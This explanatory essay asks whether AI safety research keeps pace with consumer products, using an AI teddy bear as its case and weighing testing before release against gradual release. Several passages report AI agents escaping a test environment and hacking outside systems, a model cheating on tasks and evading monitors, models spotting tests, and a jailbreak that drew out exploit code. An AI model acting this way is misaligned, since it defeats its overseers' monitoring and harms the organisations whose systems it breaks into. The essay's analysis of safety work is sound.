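# Can AI safety research keep pace with AI in consumer products?

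## AI in everyday products and the research meant to make it safe

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and work to make that harm less likely. They test systems before and after release, examine the computation inside them, and look for training methods that make them behave as people intend. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of this work has concerned consumer products. The same few systems now answer questions in chat apps and search engines, run assistants on phones and in cars, and talk with children through stuffed animals.

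Such a product runs on an AI model, a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, and often images and sound, until it can produce a fitting reply to almost any request. Training a leading model takes money and computing power that few companies have. Companies that train models are called developers, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Companies that build someone else's model into their own product or service, such as a bank's help desk or a talking bear, are called deployers. (OpenAI's guides call these business customers "developers" too, so the word can have either meaning in quotations.) Developers and deployers know different things about a product and can test different parts of it, and much of the argument over consumer AI is about which of them should do the testing.

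### How many people use it

ChatGPT is the largest chatbot. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion active users by the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Facebook took eight and a half years from launch to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In early November, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. He also said that 250 million people use its voice mode each week and that it gets about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). More than 100 million users now pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese-language brief on a Bloomberg story.

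Google's chatbot, Gemini, is close behind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, and credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The billion are monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). People who use AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, type queries about three times as long as traditional ones (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*).

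These are the companies' own figures, and they can't be added up to a world total because OpenAI counts weekly users, Google counts monthly users, and many people use both. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimated in February that at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems each week. ChatGPT alone has since gone well past that number. The report also found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Figures for use at work are harder to compare. OpenAI said in February that more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for their jobs, but that excludes people who use free or private accounts at work.

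User counts for chatbots also miss people who use AI inside other products. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people interact with AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it rather than build it. Phone makers ship assistants that run on Gemini or ChatGPT, and Volkswagen put ChatGPT behind the voice control of its cars in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe useful applications in health care that have spread very unevenly. Some health use also happens outside clinics, as OpenAI counts health questions among the search-like queries that people put to ChatGPT. AI toys are a smaller but visible market. Campaigners found more than 50 of them on Amazon's American site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*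 (2026).

### One model's route into a toy

A toy is a good example because many companies stand between the model and the child. Kumma is a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Until late 2025 it ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI also used in ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. Such toys usually pick up what the child says with a microphone, send it over the internet to the model along with the toymaker's standing instructions ("you are a friendly bear"), and play the reply through a speaker.

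The developer first trains the model to predict text, then refines it in further rounds by rewarding some kinds of reply and discouraging others. Much of this refining is meant to align the model, which means making it act as its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. An aligned model in a toy bear would steer a small child away from the kitchen knives even if the child asked about them in words that never appeared in training.

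At this stage almost nobody outside the developer can test anything. The developer's staff have the training data and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They can also record its activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Interpretability is the study of this internal computation to explain or predict what a model will do. A researcher might, for example, look for a pattern of activations that appears whenever a conversation turns to sexual role-play, and use it to flag those conversations. Outsiders can do this work on open-weight models, which anyone may download, but a toymaker that rents GPT-4o over the internet receives only the model's replies.

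People often confuse interpretability with explainability, which means giving a user or regulator an understandable reason for a particular output. A toymaker provides explainability when it tells a parent that "the bear would not talk about matches because fire is on its list of forbidden topics." That may be all the parent needs. But the reason comes from the toymaker's rulebook, so it gives no assurance about how the model would answer a question the rulebook doesn't cover.

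Before release comes the main round of safety evaluations. A safety evaluation is a structured test, and it can ask about a model's capabilities, its behaviour or its safeguards. All three can be put in terms of a box of matches:

- A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at all, for instance whether it can produce correct instructions for lighting a match.
- A behaviour evaluation measures what the model tends to do, for instance how often it gives those instructions when testers write to it in the voice of a six-year-old.
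- A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections hold, for instance whether a filter that blocks the instructions in the first minute still blocks them after an hour of talk.

In practice, developers use capability evaluations to test for more serious dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons.

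Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. A red-teamer might ask the bear for a bedtime story about a boy who finds a lighter, and then keep asking how the boy got it to work.

Whether a reply is acceptable can depend on who receives it. ChatGPT should tell an adult on a camping trip how to light a match, but an AI toy bear should not tell a three-year-old. A developer that tests the model without the product has to guess who will use it, and can test how it behaves with toddlers only if someone thinks of them.

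At this point the developer may let in external evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which both began as non-profits, or the British government's AI Security Institute. Their position is weak. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies grant access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side." Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with a limited number of requests, and some say they now get days where they used to get weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start earlier, during training, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. That would give evaluators more access to the model, but it would do little for the bear, which has not been built at that stage.

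The developer reports the results in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and known risks at release. In 2025, Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI published one for GPT-5. Google calls its version a model card. The developer's response to a worrying result should follow its safety framework, a published policy that specifies which test results trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that issued or updated a framework in 2025. Because a system card describes the model at release, it cannot cover a toy that another company designs a year later.

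Developers next sell access to the model to deployers, mostly through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Buying access is easy. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tried to sign up with five developers. The group found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The group then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

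The deployer is the first company that can test the whole product. FoloToy could listen to its bear as a child would, with its own instructions, filters and voice in place. It could choose another model, rewrite the instructions or block whole topics, but it could not inspect GPT-4o's activations or retrain the model from scratch. Outsiders rarely learn how much testing a toymaker has done, and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, has complained that the companies sell to families without disclosing their testing practices.

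OpenAI considers the deployer mainly responsible at this step. Its guide for API customers, *Build with child safety in mind*, says they must ensure that their users stay within the law, and urges them to plan safeguards for children from the earliest stage. The company has also told toymakers that they are responsible for keeping minors safe. There is a sound argument for this, since the toymaker knows that a three-year-old will be holding the bear and OpenAI may not. In March 2026 the company published a set of ready-made rules on violence, sexual content, dangerous challenges and similar topics, which deployers can give to a filtering model. The announcement, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), calls deployers "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products.

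But in the same announcement, OpenAI concedes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, because doing so takes both subject knowledge and deep knowledge of AI. A small toymaker is unlikely to have both, and the rules OpenAI offered were for teenagers. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on the subject, objects that developers with no child-safe version of their own chatbots let anyone with a credit card use them to build a children's product. American senators made a similar point in a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026), noting that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 yet has agreed to work with the toy company Mattel.

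OpenAI keeps some control over how deployers use its models. It says its rules bind every company on its API and that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, on the traffic. It can also cut off a customer, and it suspended FoloToy in November 2025, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Google has a stricter policy that forbids the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Gemini.

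Once the toy is in the shops, anyone who buys one can test it. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that PIRG's staff tested AI toys and found that some would hold disturbing conversations. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, judged 27% of the replies it drew from AI toys unsuitable for children, although every toy it tested had guardrails. These groups need no permission to test, so they are freer than METR or Apollo. However, they see only the replies and may not learn which model produced them. After the suspension, FoloToy still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said the company's access remained revoked. PIRG had no way to find out whether FoloToy was using the model.

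Finally, retailers can withdraw a toy or refuse to list it. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled products that PIRG had flagged in November 2026. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts have since asked Amazon and eBay to keep chatbot toys off sale until independent tests show they are safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to comply with the law, which is a weaker standard than the one the groups and experts requested.

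### What "keeping pace" can mean

When people say that safety research is or is not keeping pace with products like these, they may be making any of three claims.

One meaning of "keeping pace" is that safety tests finish before each release. This is the easiest meaning to check because it requires knowing only when the developer's evaluators finished and when the model went on sale. A developer that falls behind can hire more testers or delay the release.

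Test methods may also become less valid as models improve, and extra weeks of testing do little to fix this. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, is one possible cause of an evaluation gap, a difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in use. Tests can also become too easy. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the companies may be training on it. A developer could learn very little from such a test, even if it finished the test months before release.

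The remaining claim is that people find and fix harms before they spread. For this claim, time is counted from release, and the number of users matters a great deal. At ChatGPT's present scale, a fault that affects one user in 100,000 each week reaches 12,000 people a week. Where the fault is fixed also matters, because OpenAI's correction to a model can reach every product that runs on it, while a toymaker's filter protects only the owners of one toy.

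Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on the others. Even if OpenAI had completed every planned test of GPT-4o on time and with sound methods, a toy bear running on it could still have behaved unsafely if none of the tests involved a long conversation with a small child. So people who agree on the facts about Kumma can draw different lessons from them.

Some people think developers should not release a model until they have tested it adequately for its risks, however long that takes. Supporters of gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, reply that many faults appear only in use, so developers should widen access in steps and fix the faults they find at each step. Others want regulators and companies to check the finished product, such as a toy bear or a bank's help desk, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Some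 researchers think safety work can go much faster, especially if AI systems do a large part of it.

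## The view that release should wait for adequate tests

People who think AI releases should wait for adequate tests want developers to face the same rule as makers of medicines and passenger aircraft, who must show that a product is safe before they can sell it. In the United States, a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through trials, that a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use. An aircraft maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design meets published safety standards. The maker does most of the testing, and if the evidence is poor, the product stays off the market. In most consumer markets, by contrast, a company can sell a product until someone shows that it is dangerous.

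### Why the seller should carry the burden of proof

Supporters of this view argue partly that a developer knows far more about its model than any customer can, and that it earns money from the release. A parent whose child has had a disturbing conversation with a toy has a recording at best. If the model stays on sale until that parent proves harm, the burden of proof falls on the person least able to meet it.

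Senator Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, that the heads of the big AI companies "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology." He calls it irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Representative Greg Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." Though his comparison is rhetorical, a food truck usually does need a permit before it sells food, and no federal statute requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

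Another argument for waiting is that people exposed to untested AI have not given informed consent. Volunteers in a drug trial are told about the risks, sign a form and may leave. People who try a new chatbot click through its terms of service, and a three-year-old with a talking bear has not agreed to anything. AI can also affect people who don't use it and had no say in how it was tested. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

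Some releases also cannot be undone. When Anthropic had to withdraw a model in June 2026, it could cut off every customer at once because people reached the model through services that Anthropic could switch off. If it had published the weights, copies would have stayed on other people's machines. The case for testing first is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can only act on a bad test result before publication.

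The comparison with medicines is imperfect, though. A blood-pressure pill has a fixed formula and a stated purpose, and a trial can measure its effect on blood pressure. GPT-4o ran in both ChatGPT and a teddy bear, and no single trial could cover both uses. Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Supporters of waiting can accept both points. The FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and a regulator could in principle approve a model for office work but not for toys.

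### Delaying one release, or slowing the whole field

The modest version of this view is that each model or product should wait for its own tests. A developer can do this alone. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at breaking into computers. It could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

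The far more demanding version of this view is that companies should slow or stop developing more capable models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

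Sanders and Casar's bill, which Congress has not passed, combines the two versions. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could then continue, subject to review. Superintelligence would stay banned permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who broke the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read strictly, that definition could cover models already on sale. In March, Sanders had proposed a blunter measure, a bill that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted AI safety legislation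 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Many employees of AI companies want at least the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 named or anonymous signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

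Anthropic adopted the phrase a month later, after disclosing that its models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means arrangements that stop companies from undercutting one another on safety. Anthropic thinks these arrangements need government as well as industry, and it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" of this kind as soon as possible.

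A single company can also slow its own development, though not its competitors', so this division does not quite match the one between delaying a release and slowing development. Anthropic slowed its own development in April 2026, when it froze changes to its main training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. After the summer's incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks.

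The incidents also give supporters of the stronger version their best argument against the modest one. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes powerful, unreleased models that broke out of their test environments inside AI companies and attempted cyberattacks. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. A talking bear, by contrast, can do harm only once a child switches it on, so a check before sale is early enough.

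### What happened when the US government imposed delays

The Trump administration had promised not to burden AI companies, but in the summer of 2026 it held back models made by two of them. It first issued an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the final order ruled out any mandatory licence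 or approval.

The US government forced Anthropic to recall a model three days after its release. On 9 June the company had released two versions: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

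The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company ran the same tasks on other models over the next two weeks. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

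The government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, although it was unclear what officials had required of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

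Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 partners got access on 26 June. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, as Quartz (2026) reported.

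OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes much of the company's own testing. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of computing time on a standard chip running automated attacks to find jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also meant the preview to show whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

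Much less is known about the government's part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI did the extra testing while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, but not which tests CAISI ran or what result would have prevented the model's release. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The government finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

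These weeks are therefore a poor test of the idea. They show that a government can obtain a delay of two or three weeks, and that a developer can use the time to fix a particular vulnerability. It is doubtful whether fixing the one in Fable 5 made the public much safer, since weaker models could do the same work. The government said it was worried about cyberattacks, and clearing a model for that risk does not establish how it talks to a lonely teenager. Other warning signs did not obviously count. The Center for AI Safety noted that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new series, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setting.

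The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether export-control law fits the order against Anthropic. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner warns that a president could secretly favour one company, or give his own party early access before an election. But Conner and Anthropic object mainly to how the government used its power. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts, and Anthropic supports a power to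 block unsafe releases under a transparent statute.

### What waiting costs

The most immediate drawback of waiting is losing the good that a model would have done in the meantime. OpenAI complained that the limited preview "keeps the best tools" from users and from the people who defend computer systems. AEI, a free-market think tank, fears that licensing would become a barrier that protects established companies. The secret framework has given that fear some support. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

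Supporters of waiting reply that people kept their old tools during both delays, and that two weeks is not long. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The reply is persuasive for a short wait with a known end, but much weaker for a pause of unknown length, during which people would go without whatever the next models could have done in medicine or science.

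Waiting may also let less careful companies gain ground. This was the loudest public objection to the draft executive order, and RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Anthropic's own conduct supports the objection. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, but it later dropped the pledge and cited its competitors, according to PC Gamer. Its current calls for a slowdown have also met suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the 4 June call came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public.

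The usual answer is that a pause should bind everyone. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls, and LawAI proposes a deal with China that links the pace of AI development to trade. No such deal exists yet, so a country that stopped development alone would be taking a risk. Testing rules for products carry less of this risk. A government can require the same test of every company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based, just as foreign drugmakers must satisfy the FDA. These rules would do little about model weights that anyone can download from abroad.

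The hardest complaint to answer is that there is no agreed test to pass. Anthropic argued in June that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model immune. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first point, at least.

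People who put the burden of proof on the seller argue that a missing test is a reason to wait. A drug company can't sell a pill by arguing that nobody knows how to test it. The FDA still approves drugs with side effects when the benefits outweigh them, so the standard isn't perfection. But this approach works only if someone can say in advance what evidence would be enough. For cyberattacks, a regulator could start by asking, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, whether the model gives an attacker anything that tools already on the market don't. There is no comparably simple question for the loss of human control, the harm Sanders and Casar most want to prevent.

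## The view that safety is learned through gradual release

Supporters of gradual release, or iterative deployment, expect tests before release to miss many problems, and they want developers to find these by widening access to a model in steps. They think a missing test is often a reason to start using a model, carefully and with few people, because nobody can write a good test for a failure that nobody has imagined. They still accept testing before release. OpenAI, the policy's best-known advocate, cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026 after its own tests showed that the model fell short of its safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

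### Why use might teach more than tests

The main argument is that users do things testers never think of. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models.

Some faults are also too rare to show up in small trials. If a fault affects one user in 100,000 each week, a week's trial with 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000 people. No developer can hire that many testers. Automated tests can run as many conversations, but those conversations may not resemble the ones people have.

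Small steps are also supposed to be safer than large jumps. *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI used to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work about as well as a person, would arrive suddenly. In that case, developers can only practise for it by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let developers learn how to make each system safe by using the one before.

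The argument is much weaker if progress is uneven. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's models would differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

Events in 2026 support Trager's doubt, since experience with GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor guide to what its successor, GPT-6 Astra, could do. In June, Sol could not complete a browser attack by itself. By September, Astra had built one against a well-protected browser, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

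OpenAI's other argument, made in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, is that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write regulation "while the stakes are relatively low." A teacher who has seen a chatbot write a mediocre essay can change the homework before a later model writes a good one. But a school that revises its rules once a year may face several new models between revisions.

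### From GPT-2 to the present policy

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019, because it worried that people would misuse GPT-2, a text generator. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Outside researchers studied the model between stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In a later Cornell study, people gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could retrain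 GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI could not monitor how people used GPT-2 on their own computers. It has since offered its most capable models through its own services and API, which let it monitor use.

In 2025 OpenAI said it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it believed AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the GPT-2 release had been iterative deployment all along. He wrote on X that the company seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

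OpenAI's fullest recent statement, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), puts more weight on precautions. Published in July, it calls tests before release essential but says developers should combine them with close monitoring and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier one. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the policy after the company's agents broke into other organisations' systems. He called the break-ins lessons and said facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese-language report of a *New York Times* story. Anthropic also releases some models in steps, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the Astra release to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

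### How one round works

The July statement describes a complete round of gradual release, though one inside OpenAI. The company first gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Limited access works only if the group is small enough to contain the harm and similar enough to later users to reveal the problems they would have. OpenAI's staff are a reasonable stand-in for other programmers, but they would be a poor test group for a talking bear made for three-year-olds.

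The developer then collects data on what the model does. To do this, it must run the model on computers it controls and have permission to keep and study the records. Privacy concerns limit this collection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and some customers don't want a developer to keep their conversations.

Next, developers have to notice the fault. OpenAI's staff saw the model work around restrictions that earlier models had accepted. In one case it posted results on a public website, although it had been instructed to share them only inside the company. People can't read everything a model writes for a billion users, so developers also need automatic monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for its research systems. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's activations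 continuously and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough programs. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern is serious and staff can't rule it out in another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI runs a similar monitor whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, for instance to run code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra misbehaved less than Sol in tests but also revealed less in its written reasoning, which the monitor reads. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that works on one model may therefore miss faults in the next.

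Once developers have found a fault, they must correct it or withdraw the model. To correct it, they need to know the cause and have a way to check the repair. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and OpenAI evaluated its own safeguards.

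Finally, the developer widens access. It needs to decide beforehand what result would stop it, or access will widen on schedule regardless of the results. OpenAI restored limited access for its staff and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The public steps can be much shorter. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can notice within a few days that a model keeps deleting people's files, but it needs longer to notice that the model makes people lonelier.

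### When learning from use is safe

Learning from use is a good policy when the harm meets four conditions:

- It is small, so that the first people affected do not pay too much for the lesson.
- It is visible, so that a user, monitor or researcher notices it soon.
- It is traceable, so that the developer can connect it to the model and find the cause.
- It is reversible, so that a correction stops the harm and the people affected can recover.

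OpenAI accepts at least part of this. In 2023 it wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In 2025 it added that it might then restrict a model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

A wrong recipe usually meets all four conditions. If ChatGPT tells a cook to use three tablespoons of salt instead of three teaspoons, the cook tastes the soup, finds the mistake in the chat and eats something else. If enough cooks complain, OpenAI can correct the model for everyone. But if ChatGPT recommends keeping home-made garlic oil at room temperature, the oil can cause botulism. The oil may taste normal, the symptoms may take days to appear, and the illness can kill, so the developer should test for that mistake before release.

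Emotional dependence is a harder case. A man who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night may feel better each night and have fewer friends by spring. The harm is hard to see in the company's data, where his heavy use looks like satisfaction. He might also have lost those friends anyway, so researchers would need to compare him with similar people who used the chatbot less. The harm is only partly reversible, because taking the chatbot away can cause distress, as it did for some users when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Gradual release can help here only if someone measures dependence and follows users for months.

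Developers can't reverse the release of a model's weights, whatever fault they find, because they can't recall the copies. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that later advances in safety may not undo the spread of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI itself relied on testing before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It retrained a model to be harmful to find out whether a malicious person could give the model dangerous abilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks. Outside experts reviewed the method and got OpenAI to change parts of it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

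### Objections and replies

Critics complain that users are harmed while the developer learns. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Altman answers that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). He excludes the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. His answer is reasonable for an adult who chooses to use ChatGPT and benefits from it, but it offers little to someone who has never used ChatGPT and loses their savings to a scam written with it.

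A better reply is that developers can choose who uses a product first. OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that those businesses could fix weaknesses in their own systems. They had something to gain from early access and were better able than most to understand the risk. A toymaker could similarly begin with a few dozen families who know they are in a trial and can return the bear.

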